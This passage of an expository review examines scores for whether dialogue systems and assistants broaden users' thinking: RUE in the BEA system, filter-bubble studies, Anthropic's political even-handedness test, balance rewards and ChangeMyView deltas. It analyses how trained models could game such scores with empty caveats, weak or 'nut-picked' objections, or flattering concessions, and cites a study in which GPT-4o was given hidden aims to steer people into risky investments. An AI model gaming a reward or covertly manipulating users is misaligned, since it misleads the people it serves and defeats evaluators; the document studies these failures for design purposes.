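The paper's final step uses 0.74 where it should use 0.49. Using 0.74 would give 0.87, but the stated result of 0.745 is correct. Weber and colleagues point out that the user would have scored 1 if she hadn't heard the one argument on her own side. Hearing it lowered her score by about a quarter of the maximum.

The same calculation for other users shows that the revised formula rewards balance only in people who are undecided:

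| User's stance on the claim | Hears only arguments against it | Hears half and half | Hears only arguments for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects it (e = 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Undecided (e = 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fairly confident in it (e = 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Accepts it (e = 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

This has some merit, because people have often heard the case for their own side many times, so the opposing case is more likely to be new to them. But some people hold a view for poor reasons, like the bypass user who relied on her neighbour's word, and they could learn a lot from a good argument for what they already believe. The revised score would penalise them for choosing to hear it.

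A more serious problem is that a user's score can fall when an argument persuades her. Suppose she begins at e = 1, hears only opposing arguments and scores 1. The arguments convince her, and her stance falls to 0. She has now heard only arguments for the position she holds, so her score also falls to 0. To recover it, she would have to listen to arguments for the view she has just given up.

A system that maximised this score would do best by presenting opposing arguments that the user hears and then rejects. Weak arguments would be ideal, and the formula does not measure an argument's strength. Developers could prevent the collapse by fixing e at the user's opening opinion, but the score would then not reflect any opinions she formed during the conversation.

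### Offering the opposing argument

Weber and colleagues also used the score to decide when BEA should intervene. Each time the user requests a pro or con argument, BEA calculates what her RUE would be after each available argument on both sides. If the best result comes from the side she didn't ask for, BEA suggests looking at the opposite point of view. She can accept, or decline and get what she asked for.

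To test this, they told 58 crowdworkers from the UK, the US and Australia to hear at least ten arguments and form a well-founded opinion. BEA made these offers to 30 of them, and the other 28 used the same system without them. BEA made 262 offers, almost nine per person, and users accepted 201.

RUE was higher in the group that received offers. Weber and colleagues compared the groups' ranks with a Mann–Whitney test and report U = 273 with p ≤ 0.01. This U means that a randomly chosen person who received offers would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the other group about two times in three. A two-sided test gives a p-value nearer 0.02.

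This result is weak evidence that the score is valid, because BEA chose its offers to maximise RUE, the same score the researchers used to judge BEA. Once people had accepted three-quarters of the offers, RUE was almost bound to rise. The acceptance rate is more informative. It suggests that people will usually listen to an opposing argument if a system politely proposes one, at least in a study where they have a quota of arguments to hear.

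The researchers also counted how many people heard more arguments against their own position than for it. Aicher, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *BEA*, report that 24 of 30 people (80 per cent) did so in the group with offers, against 15 of 28 (54 per cent) in the control group (p = 0.032). If one person fewer in the first group had done so, the same test would have given a p-value of about 0.06.

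Over half the control group already heard more from the opposing side without any prompting, whereas BEA's designers assume that people mostly seek out arguments they agree with. The instruction to form a well-founded opinion may have made these participants more even-handed than usual, but the intervention had less bias to correct than that assumption implies.

Neither the score nor the count measures what people did with the arguments they heard. Someone who reads an objection twice and changes her mind gets the same credit for hearing it as someone who clicks past it to reach the tenth argument. The study didn't test whether participants could restate an opposing argument or say what was wrong with it.

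### Why users can decline

BEA presents each argument without taking a side, as something one could say, in phrases such as "This claim is supported by the argument that...". Weber and colleagues chose this cooperative design because they expect direct confrontation to backfire. They cite psychological research in which arguments that conflict with people's existing beliefs make them uncomfortable and therefore defensive.

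The educational theorist Richard Paul distinguished between weak and strong critical thinking. Weak critical thinkers examine other positions but use their skill to defend their own, while strong critical thinkers also examine their own views. A debating opponent may encourage the weak kind, because a user under attack looks for ways to win.

Weber and colleagues let users decline because they consider this crucial to keeping users' trust. The choice also matters for the score, especially if it becomes a reward, because a request is evidence of open-mindedness only if the user could have declined. If a system can force an opposing argument on her, it can raise her RUE without her cooperation, and the score then describes the system's behaviour.

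For similar reasons, users can't add their own arguments. The researchers want people to explore the debate without being drawn into a persuasive discussion, and they worry that users' contributions might reinforce their existing views. Aicher and colleagues admit that this can make the conversation feel constrained and artificial. In future work, they would like BEA to search for arguments on both sides of whatever a user raises. The restriction also excludes some of the best evidence of critical thinking, since a user can't give BEA her own answer to an objection.

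A user who keeps hearing from the other side may also lose interest. In a separate study with 84 people, 46 heard the arguments from a human-like avatar and 38 used a text version. The avatar group found the conversation more natural and engaging, but opinions about marriage did not differ significantly between the groups. Weber and colleagues plan to maximise RUE and user satisfaction together. That may be necessary to keep people using the system, but rewarding satisfaction would bring back the incentives for flattery that a growth score is supposed to counteract.

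### Self-imposed filter bubbles

People create a self-imposed filter bubble when they attend mainly to information that fits their beliefs, whereas an online filter bubble arises when software selects material that fits their past behaviour. *Self-imposed Filter Bubble Model for Argumentative Dialogues* (Aicher, Kornmüller and colleagues, 2023) tried out a model of self-imposed bubbles in an online study with 102 participants. In a follow-up, *Towards Breaking the Self-imposed Filter Bubble in Argumentative Dialogues* (Aicher, Kornmüller and colleagues, 2023), the group built a system to get people out of them.

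The model describes the user with four numbers. One is the version of RUE that measures balance. "Personal relevance" is how much she says each subtopic matters to her, and "true knowledge" is how much she has heard that she didn't already know. "False knowledge" is higher when she marks arguments as factually incorrect less often. Lower numbers mean she is more likely to be in a bubble.

It is strange to include false knowledge in a measure of critical thinking. Aicher and colleagues define everything in the database as accurate, so a user who disputes an argument counts as misinformed. But the marriage debate includes one argument that marriage gives children no more stability than any other monogamous relationship, and another that it gives them far more. These can't both be right, so a user who thinks carefully has good reason to reject at least one, and saying so lowers her score.

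The new system does not intervene in the user's first five requests. After that, it compares her position with two benchmarks from an earlier study, which gave some users arguments that matched their interests and others random ones. If she is below the first benchmark, the system always picks the argument that most increases her RUE and true knowledge. If she is between the two, it decides whether to do this based on her last three turns. If she is above the second, it gives her what she asked for unless her position has just worsened. When it substitutes an argument, it explains why, and she can go back to the previous one.

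Sixty people aged 22 to 41 took part in a university laboratory study in October 2022. They spoke to a system for about 34 minutes and heard 22 arguments on average. Half used the bubble-breaking system. The other half used one that gave them the side they requested and, when they seemed to lose interest, suggested whatever was most likely to appeal to them.

| | Bubble-breaking system | Interest-based system |
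|---|---|---|
| RUE | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| True knowledge | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Interest in the topic, before → after (out of 5) | 3.47 → 3.97 | 3.67 → 3.20 |
| Users who switched sides | 11 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

As in the crowdworker study, the system with the higher RUE selected arguments to increase RUE. BEA had asked permission before presenting an opposing argument, but this system presented one without asking, so users could only object afterwards. The score therefore reflects the system's choices as well as the user's open-mindedness.

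The number of people who switched sides is better evidence, because the system wasn't selecting arguments for that outcome. More than a third of the bubble-breaking group switched, and the average opinion ended near the middle of the scale. But the comparison group wasn't neutral, because its members heard more than twice as many pro as con arguments and on average moved towards the view that marriage is outdated. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the interest-based system keeping people from switching. The study also didn't examine why people switched, so some of the 11 who did may have been worn down by half an hour of opposing arguments rather than having understood a good one.

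People in the bubble-breaking group also asked more often for arguments against their own opinion. These made up 43 per cent of their requests that specified a side, compared with only 15 per cent of requests in the interest-based group. After about the eleventh argument, people in the bubble-breaking group asked for pro and con almost equally or stopped specifying a side. This is the most encouraging result in the study because it concerns what users chose for themselves. However, the system kept overriding requests for one side, so some users may have concluded that there was little point in making them.

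### Rewarding what users write about an argument

Aicher, Minker and Ultes proposed RUE for training systems in 2021, but no one appears to have published a system trained on it. The bubble-breaking system follows fixed rules, and its designers left reinforcement learning to future work.

*How Different, or Different How?* (Tarvirdians, Lorena and Oertel, 2026) describes the closest later example, a system that learns from a different reward. It shows each participant five views on whether to allow animal hunting, drawn from 364 posted on a debating website. After each view, it asks five fixed questions about what the speaker thinks, what reasons and assumptions lie behind it, and how it relates to the participant's own position. Each of the participant's 25 answers gets a score from 0 for a bare assertion to 3 for two or more distinct reasons.

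Those scores are the reward for a bandit, a simple learning algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how well each option has worked, usually picks the best and occasionally tries another. Each option is a limit on how far the views may be from the user's own. The bandit picks one limit per session and updates its estimates afterwards.

This reward at least requires the user to do something with an argument after hearing it. But two bad reasons score as highly as two good ones, and the system could raise the reward by finding views that are easy to write about.

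The experiment compared two ways of describing a viewpoint. One gave each view a single rating from strongly against hunting to strongly for it. The other recorded whether the view was for, against or neutral on each of five concepts, such as hunters and outdoor activity, so it could distinguish between views that disagreed with the user's on different concepts. People in the five-concept group came across an average of 13.7 of the 15 possible combinations of concept and position, compared with 11.0 in the single-rating group. All 63 participants who finished used a system with the bandit, so the experiment didn't test whether the reward helped.

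This broader exposure didn't produce a detectable gain in understanding. The average score for giving reasons, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.40 in the five-concept group and 0.44 in the single-rating group. At the end, participants tried to reconstruct one of the views by marking its position on all five concepts. The five-concept group got 48.7 per cent right and the single-rating group 43.9 per cent, where guessing would give 33.3 per cent. Neither difference was reliable. Tarvirdians and colleagues caution that the study was big enough to detect only large effects, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

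The reconstruction task comes closer than RUE to checking whether a user can state an opposing view fairly, and a computer can mark it. The researchers acknowledge that it also tests memory. Participants did about as well on concepts where they disagreed with the view (51 per cent right) as on those where they agreed (56 per cent), but they got only 35 per cent right where they or the view took no position. A system rewarded for accurate reconstructions could therefore improve its results by avoiding views that are neutral on some concepts, and its users would then hear less from people who are partly undecided.

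## Scoring whether an answer presents the other side

RUE requires a user to pick from a fixed collection of arguments. An ordinary assistant writes its own arguments, but a developer can still check whether its answer to a contested question gives the case against the user's view as well as the case for it. The check needs only the text of the answer, so a model judge can run it millions of times during training. But a perfect score doesn't show that the user read the objection or thought about it.

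### What developers ask of an answer

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how Claude should behave on the company's own platforms. Claude should not volunteer political opinions and should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. It should stay accurate on every topic, try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* commits that company to keeping ChatGPT objective by default, with the user in control. The commitment comes from the "Seeking the Truth Together" principle in the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI tests for bias with about 500 prompts on 100 topics.

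Anthropic tries to get Claude to follow its rules partly through the system prompt, the instructions Claude receives before each conversation. It also rewards Claude in training for answers that fit a written list of traits, including trying to understand and explain different perspectives. This is close to an exposure score, but it rewards a general manner and doesn't check for any particular counter-argument.

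Another trait on the list, which describes Claude's role as "to inform, not to guide personal development or challenge existing beliefs", conflicts with the idea of a growth metric. Anthropic reasons that an assistant which argues more persuasively for one side fails to respect the user's independence. A reward for changing users' minds would violate this trait, but a reward for presenting the other side might not, as long as the user is free to ignore it. Anthropic calls the process experimental and says it regularly revises the traits.

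### Comparing answers to opposite requests

To measure bias, Anthropic gives a model pairs of requests that take opposite sides of one issue, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics, mostly from American politics, and nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then grades the answers.

For even-handedness, the grader compares both answers on qualities such as evidence, persuasiveness and clarity, then judges whether the first is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. A pair passes if the grader assigns "similarly helpful" a probability above 0.5. Anthropic also reports how often models refused and how often their answers acknowledged opposing perspectives.

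| Model | Even-handed | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | below 31% | below 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | below 31% | below 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic considers the top four about equal on even-handedness. In the tests, Claude had a system prompt that asks for even-handed behaviour, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. There was also political pressure to do well. Roytburg (2025) notes in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating* that the results came out as the Trump administration intensified its campaign against "woke" AI.

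Even-handedness compares two answers that a user would rarely see together. A model could pass every pair by writing an entirely one-sided essay for each position, and someone who asked only for the case for the bypass would see no arguments against it. Gemini scored highest on even-handedness but wasn't among the four models that most often acknowledged opposing views.

The opposing-perspectives column looks more relevant to growth, but its definition is odd. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the documentation for the code, the grader rates each answer's hedging from 1, for a clear, confident argument, to 5, for an answer so full of caveats that it is hard to find a position in it. Only ratings of 4 and 5 count as acknowledging opposing perspectives. An answer that takes a clear position, states one excellent objection and replies to it might get a 2 or a 3,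 and so not count. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's safety and abilities, Anthropic says the model is substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives. If the scale hasn't changed, some of that improvement may just be extra caveats.

The calculation also averages the two answers in a pair, so a pair can pass even when nearly all the caveats are in one answer. For example, if the probability of a 4 or 5 is 0.95 for the progressive answer and 0.15 for the conservative one, the average is 0.55 and the pair passes. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) uses the same grading scale but reports the gap between the two hedging ratings, which reveals this imbalance.

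The experiment by Harris and colleagues also gives some evidence that the even-handedness score detects real slant. They trained a small Llama model on deliberately slanted political writing, and it then passed 49.8 per cent of pairs. The original model passed 82.0 per cent when instructed to be unbiased. A third version was trained on examples that each named the slant they were written to satisfy, and it passed 64.8 per cent when asked for an unbiased answer. Claude models wrote the training texts and graded the results, so Harris and colleagues treat the figures only as evidence of the direction of the effects.

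### How far graders agree

Anthropic had two other models grade a sample of the answers. On even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with Sonnet 4.5's grades 94 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 did 92 per cent. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85 per cent of the time.

Agreement comes easily when most pairs are even-handed, because two careless graders who nearly always choose "similarly helpful" will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

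κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Anthropic reports a kappa of 0.76 between the two Claude models and 0.55 between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The second pair agreed 92 per cent of the time, but a kappa of 0.55 implies that they would have agreed about 82 per cent of the time by chance. The graders also worked from the same instructions, so any flaw in those instructions would affect all of them.

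In Anthropic's comparison, the scores that Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave each model were less closely correlated for opposing perspectives (0.76) than for even-handedness (0.86). Anthropic had to lower the threshold for counting an answer from 0.5 to 0.1 to bring Claude's ratings into line with GPT-5's. GPT-5 evidently rated answers as heavily hedged much more often, so the percentages in the table would probably have been higher if it had been the main grader.

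### Mentioning, stating and answering an objection

An answer can mention that an objection exists, state it well, or respond to it. A score that checks only for mentions is easy to satisfy, even with a lopsided answer that covers both sides. For example, the appendix of *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) includes a prompt for a 120 to 160 word answer with "a brief, modest argument" for the progressive side and a strong, well-developed one for the conservative side.

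To pass the ideological Turing test, someone must describe a view they may not hold in terms that its supporters would recognise and accept. The test adapts the original Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in a written conversation. Anthropic says Claude should be able to pass the ideological version. A developer could run it by showing people who oppose rent control several statements of their position, some written by the assistant and some by real opponents, and asking which they would accept as their own. The assistant passes if they accept both kinds about equally often.

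Anthropic's grader compares the quality of two answers without asking supporters of either view whether the answers represent them. Asking supporters also has weaknesses. They may accept a statement because it flatters them or repeats a familiar slogan, and they may accept false evidence for their side. Supporters can also hold the same view for different reasons. One opponent of rent control cares about property rights and another about the supply of flats, so a statement that satisfies both may be too vague to challenge anyone.

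For answering an objection, there is a useful scheme in Giovannelli and Kent (2026), *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*. They describe a system called CHAL, in which language models with different philosophical outlooks attack one another's positions over several rounds. Each debater keeps a list of the strongest arguments against its own position. Every entry states the argument as an opponent would put it, identifies the part of the position it attacks, gives the debater's reply, and rates that reply:

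| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Sufficient | The reply fully addresses the objection |
| Partial | It addresses some of the objection but leaves gaps |
| Unaddressed | There is no adequate reply yet |
| Moot | The debater has withdrawn the claim under attack |

"Moot" is a valuable addition, because it recognises that dropping a bad claim is also a good response to an objection.

The debaters rate their own replies, so they could call every one sufficient. To discourage this, a separate adjudicator model decides who won each exchange. A debater that loses must add the winning argument to its list, and it can't rate its reply to that argument above "partial" until it finds a better one. Opponents can also attack any reply they think is overrated.

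These rules depend on the adjudicator's standards. In debates about free will, Giovannelli and Kent pitted an empiricist, who trusts only observation, against a supernaturalist, who also accepts faith and revelation. The empiricist did better when the adjudicator scored only logic, and the supernaturalist did better when it scored only ethics, though the supernaturalist's arguments were similar. Graders scoring answers about rent control would face the same difficulty. One might accept "people shouldn't lose their homes" as a full reply to an objection about housing supply, while another might think it changes the subject.

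### Two answers on rent control

Suppose a user says she supports a cap on rents in her city and asks what the assistant thinks. Two invented answers begin with the same paragraph on how caps protect tenants from sudden increases. The first then ends: "However, some people disagree. Although rent control has many supporters, the issue is complex and there are many perspectives to consider."

The second answer says the strongest objection is that owners who can't raise the rent may sell their flats or convert them to another use, leaving fewer homes for people still looking. It cites a study that compared capped flats with similar uncapped ones, and reports how many left the rental market. It adds that exempting new buildings would preserve the incentive to build, but owners of older flats could still sell.

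A careful grader would check how an answer handles objections, whereas a crude one might count phrases such as "however", "although", "some people disagree", "complex" and "many perspectives".

| Check | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrases found | 5 | 0 |
| Mentions that there is an objection | Yes | Yes |
| States it in terms an opponent would accept | No | Yes |
| Gives evidence for it | No | Yes |
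| Replies to it | Unaddressed | Partial |

If training rewarded the phrase counter's score, the assistant would learn to write answers like the first. Anthropic's hedging scale is more sophisticated but might also favour the first answer, because the second is clear throughout.

Even capable models can disagree when judging the same answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* examines why GPT-5 and Claude, grading with the same instructions, disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer merely acknowledged that the issue was complex and that people had different perspectives. Claude gave more weight to substance and marked such pairs as uneven.

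### Caveats, weak objections and false balance

Boilerplate caveats are the cheapest way to raise a score for balance. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, designed a reward to prevent this. One score measures how balanced an answer's language and framing are, and another measures how much real help it gives. They warn that rewarding balance alone pushes a model towards hedging, refusing and giving both sides without resolving anything. Rewarding helpfulness alone pushes it to argue uncritically for whatever the user requests. On the prompts that test for balance, they therefore use

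reward = balance score × helpfulness score

Multiplying the scores gives an empty but perfectly balanced answer almost no credit, whereas adding them would still give it full points for balance.

Phan and colleagues used this method to train Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, on about 1,000 prompts. On their own tests, the model's consistency in tone and framing across opposing subjects rose from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent, and its helpfulness from 51.6 to 95.1 per cent. Its score on Anthropic's paired prompts rose from 82 to 98 per cent, but they used a different model judge, so the figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's. Instructions alone did less. When they gave Claude models Anthropic's published even-handedness instructions, consistency rose but helpfulness fell by about the same amount.

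A helpful answer can still choose its objections badly. If an assistant has to raise an objection and reply to it, choosing a weak one makes the task easier. It could tell the rent-control supporter that some landlords think tenants don't deserve security, and then refute that at length. Phan and colleagues list a version of this among 38 techniques of political manipulation, under the name "nut-picking", which means presenting the other side's most extreme or embarrassing examples as typical of it.

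CHAL's ratings alone wouldn't catch the trick, since a full reply to a silly objection counts as sufficient. The grader also needs to know which objections the answer should have raised. A developer could ask people who hold the opposing view for their best arguments and check the answer against that list. This would take work on every topic, and an answer would get no credit for a good objection that nobody had thought to put on the list.

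False balance means presenting a question as evenly contested when the evidence strongly favours one side. Anthropic's rules require a model to represent several perspectives only on questions without a consensus, but its test rewards similar answers to both requests in a pair. Some requests ask what research supports a position. If most of the research supports one side, an honest model will have less research to cite for the other, and the grader may mark the pair as uneven. A careful grader might allow for this, because the criteria for explanations include accuracy, but none of its three verdicts is for answers that differ for good reason.

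Phan and colleagues' method has a related weakness. For each topic, a model writes one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer, and training gives the most credit for balance to answers midway between them. They say this leaves consensus positions alone, but acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus view. If the two sample answers are lopsided, the trained model will learn a lopsided idea of balance.

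False balance can make a well-informed user's beliefs less accurate. Suppose she gives a true claim a credence of 0.95, then lowers it to 0.6 after reading an answer that argues both sides at equal length and with equal confidence. Her Brier score worsens from 0.0025 to 0.16, but the answer would still score well on presenting the other side.

### Rewarding a model for arguing well

Another way to avoid empty caveats is to reward the quality of the whole argument. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried this at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They hoped that a model that argued better about moral dilemmas would also judge them better.

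The study used 156 dilemmas from four classic novels, including *Les Misérables*, and a logic program checked that the duties in each dilemma conflicted. Pairing each dilemma with each of five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism, gave 780 prompts. For each prompt, a small Gemma model wrote eight arguments from the assigned theory. The same model then compared all 28 pairs of arguments, in both orders, and chose the better argument overall. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

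The researchers turned these comparisons into a strength, s, for each argument. They modelled the probability that argument i beats argument j as

e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + ν e^(sⱼ))

where ν is greater than 1 and leaves room for ties. If ν is 2 and the arguments are equally strong, each wins a third of the time and they tie the rest. After a penalty for length, arguments that were stronger than the others in their group earned a positive reward.

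The judge seemed sound before training. On 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people, it agreed with human raters' preferences in 78.5 per cent of the cases where its choice didn't depend on the order of the arguments. Agreement was 93.3 per cent where the human preference was strongest.

Training nevertheless moved the model from exploratory analysis towards categorical verdicts. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared its answers to the same dilemmas on the first and second passes through the training set. Words such as "must" and "should" increased by 1.01 standard deviations, while "because" became rarer, as did "though" and "even if", which often introduce a concession to the other side. Much of the increase in "must" and "should" came from longer answers, and adjusting for length reduces it to 0.26 standard deviations. "May" and "might" also increased, so the researchers call the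 new style decisive rather than dogmatic.

They then compared the trained model with the original on tests it hadn't trained on:

| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous dilemma changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice was indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sided with the narrator, whichever party told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
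| Model chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more consistent and direct, but it was no less sycophantic and somewhat worse at identifying the moral of a fable. It also accepted users' framing more often. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts adopts the easiest premise available, the one in the user's message. That would be a serious fault in an assistant meant to improve users' thinking, because the premise may be what they need to question.

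The same pattern appeared when they used invented dilemmas instead of literary ones, and when they trained the model's private reasoning directly as well as its answers. But they trained only one small model, once in each configuration, and no human assessed the arguments it wrote. The model always judged its own work, so the experiment can't separate the effects of rewarding argument quality from the effects of self-judging.

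## Detecting a changed mind in text

An answer's quality doesn't reliably show whether it changed the user's mind, so a score has to be based on the user's reply. Users often tell an assistant "good point" or "I hadn't thought of that", and a model judge could identify such remarks in every conversation without a survey. Much of the evidence on how well this would work comes from ChangeMyView, because people there say openly when an argument has persuaded them.

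### The delta

Posters on ChangeMyView state a view, explain it in at least 500 characters and invite strangers to argue against it. Under the rules, they should accept that they may be wrong and answer their challengers promptly. To mark a reply that changed their view, posters award it a delta and must explain why and how it did so. A program called DeltaBot confirms the award and keeps a leaderboard of the people who have earned the most deltas.

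*Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) collected about 20,600 discussions from the forum's first two and a half years, containing 1.26 million posts and replies. To find out what successful arguments have in common, it matched each winning reply with the losing reply in the same discussion that used the most similar words. One pair responded to a post arguing that careful drivers should be free to choose their own speed. The user who lost asked who would define recklessness and how courts would settle blame after a crash. The user who won the delta described coming up fast behind someone doing 40 miles an hour on a highway.

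Winning replies tended to be longer and calmer, with more links and more hedges such as "it could be the case". The most informative feature was how little their vocabulary overlapped with the post's. One of the measures of overlap was

words that appear in both texts / words that appear in either text

so a reply that brought in new subject matter scored low. Using only measures of this kind, a simple statistical model picked the winner in 65.1 per cent of new pairs. A model that looked at which words each reply contained managed 59.6 per cent. Tan and colleagues don't claim that any of these features causes people to change their minds.

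They also tried to predict, from the post alone, whether its author would give anyone a delta. People shown two posts, one by someone who later changed her mind and one by someone who didn't, did no better than chance at telling which was which. The statistical model scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Open-mindedness is evidently hard to detect from how someone states an opinion, even on a forum where everyone has volunteered to be challenged.

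Declared changes of mind are much rarer per comment than per discussion. *The language of opinion change on social media* (Monti, Aiello and colleagues, 2022) covers 46,046 ChangeMyView posts on political and social issues, with 3,690,687 comments. Only 38,165 comments, about 1 per cent, earned a delta, but 20,239 posts, or 44 per cent, had at least one comment that did. In the busier discussions that Tan and colleagues examined, about 30 per cent of posters gave a delta. Labelling whole discussions is therefore an easier task for a judge than labelling single messages, where declared changes are very rare. An assistant is the only challenger in its conversations, whereas a ChangeMyView poster may hear from dozens of people.

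### What a delta leaves out

*Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes. In a reversal, the poster abandons her view. The supporter of the bypass might decide that it won't reduce traffic after all. In a modification, she revises or qualifies her view, perhaps deciding that the bypass will reduce traffic only if the town closes the old road. In a concession, she grants that the other side has made a good point but doesn't fully change her mind. She might accept that new roads attract drivers and still expect the centre to be quieter. Any of these could earn a delta, and the delta wouldn't show which had occurred.

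A poster's confidence can also drop from 0.8 to 0.7 without her thinking the change is worth announcing. She may privately accept an argument but not want to admit it to the stranger who made it, or she may come to accept it only a week later. Freeborn and colleagues think the delta almost certainly understates these smaller, private and delayed changes.

Deltas also come from an unusual group of people. Posters choose the topic and ask for opposition, and moderators keep the discussion civil. Most people who ask an assistant about rent control haven't asked it to change their minds. A judge trained on the forum would be fitted to how willing debaters concede in public, and people may concede differently to a chatbot. Its training data would also mark changes of view with a special symbol and a written explanation, neither of which assistant users supply.

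The poster's explanation is the part most worth copying because it gives a reader something to check, even though it doesn't prove that the poster has understood the argument. "You've convinced me" could be just politeness, but "I hadn't realised that a slow driver is dangerous because everyone behind expects a higher speed" at least identifies the argument that persuaded the poster.

### Predicting a delta before it happens

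Language models are poor at predicting which arguments will earn a delta. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested this on 3,016 pairs of replies to 2,262 posts from Tan's collection. One reply in each pair had earned a delta without further discussion. The other, drawn at random from the same thread, had not. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3, each played the poster and decided, one reply at a time, whether the reply had changed the poster's view. Under the instructions, a meaningful change was enough, and the poster didn't have to give up the whole position.

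The models got between 41.1 and 46.1 per cent of these judgements wrong. Exactly half the replies had earned a delta, so guessing would get 50 per cent wrong on average. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5.

Models with similar error rates made quite different errors:

| Model and role | Missed a real delta | Predicted a delta that the poster didn't give |
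|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 as the poster | 30.9% | 13.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 as the poster | 21.7% | 21.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the poster | 8.0% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as an observer | 38.2% | 8.6% |

The percentages are shares of all judgements, so Gemini in the poster's role accepted three-quarters of the arguments that had failed. When the researchers instead asked it to predict, as an outsider, whether the poster would be persuaded, it became one of the models that tended to answer no. All eight models answered no more often under this instruction. A developer could therefore raise or lower the apparent number of changed minds a good deal by rewording the judge's instructions.

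Both the models and the posters favoured longer replies and replies with links. But posters were more likely to give a delta to a reply whose vocabulary differed from their own, as Tan and colleagues had found, whereas the models preferred replies whose vocabulary was close to the post's. Posters also favoured confident wording, which had no detectable effect on the models' judgements. Purely emotional replies persuaded posters 42 per cent of the time but won a favourable judgement from the models only 24 per cent of the time on average, although such replies were only 1 per cent of the sample. The models gave more credit than people did to combinations of arguments that included an appeal to expertise or personal experience. It made no measurable difference whether the post was about facts, values or policy.

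If a developer used such forecasts as a reward, these preferences would teach the assistant to stay near the user's own framing and to sound authoritative. The assistant would have less incentive to raise the unfamiliar considerations that people find persuasive. Adding more judges might not help much. Chen and colleagues found that the models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with the posters, so a panel would tend to repeat the same mistakes.

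However, this experiment tests forecasting. The models saw the original post and one argument, but not the poster's response. A judge reading a finished conversation has a much easier job, at least when the user says plainly that she has changed her mind. The labels are also imperfect, because some of the "failed" arguments may have succeeded after further discussion. In those cases, a model that predicted a change was partly right.

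Freeborn and colleagues gave their models more to go on. They cut each conversation off at a random point and asked two versions of Llama 3.1 how likely the poster was to change her mind, on a scale from 1 to 10. They converted the answers to probabilities and calculated the Brier score, then compared it with a reference forecast based on the overall rate of success:

skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / reference Brier score)

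A skill of 0 means the model did no better than the reference, which predicts the average every time. The larger model scored −0.35 and the smaller one −0.22. After the researchers used a little data to rescale the answers, the scores rose to −0.03 and −0.02, so by this measure reading part of the conversation still gave no advantage. These models are old and fairly small, but GPT-5.5's kappa of 0.178 suggests that newer ones haven't solved the problem.

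In the same study, conceding points and showing empathy predicted a delta, while attacking the poster's assumptions and changing the subject predicted failure. Logical reasoning and evidence had a small negative association with success. Monti and colleagues, using a different classifier, found that comments that conveyed knowledge were the most strongly associated with success. The results may differ because of how replies were labelled. Freeborn's categories came mostly from language models with limited human checking, and the "logical reasoning" label may cover replies that only mention some evidence.

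Freeborn and colleagues argue that conceding a point can create enough common ground for the other person to consider the evidence. This is plausible, and good teachers do it. But an assistant trained on deltas could learn to concede points without presenting the evidence, and so return to just agreeing with people.

### How much a transcript reveals

Reading the user's side of the conversation helps, though less than one might expect. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) asked 1,035 people in Britain and the United States to rate a statement from 0 to 100, talk to GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges, and rate it again. The conversations were about practical questions, such as whether to start investing. In some, GPT-4o had a hidden aim, which could be benign or harmful, such as getting the person to put money into risky investments.

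Four models then read each transcript, along with the statement and the first rating, and predicted the second rating. The correlation between predicted and actual shifts ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o did best, with a typical error (root mean square) of 20 points. Guessing the average shift for everyone, without reading the transcripts, would have given a typical error of about 22 points, the standard deviation of the shifts. Information about the person's background and personality didn't consistently improve the predictions.

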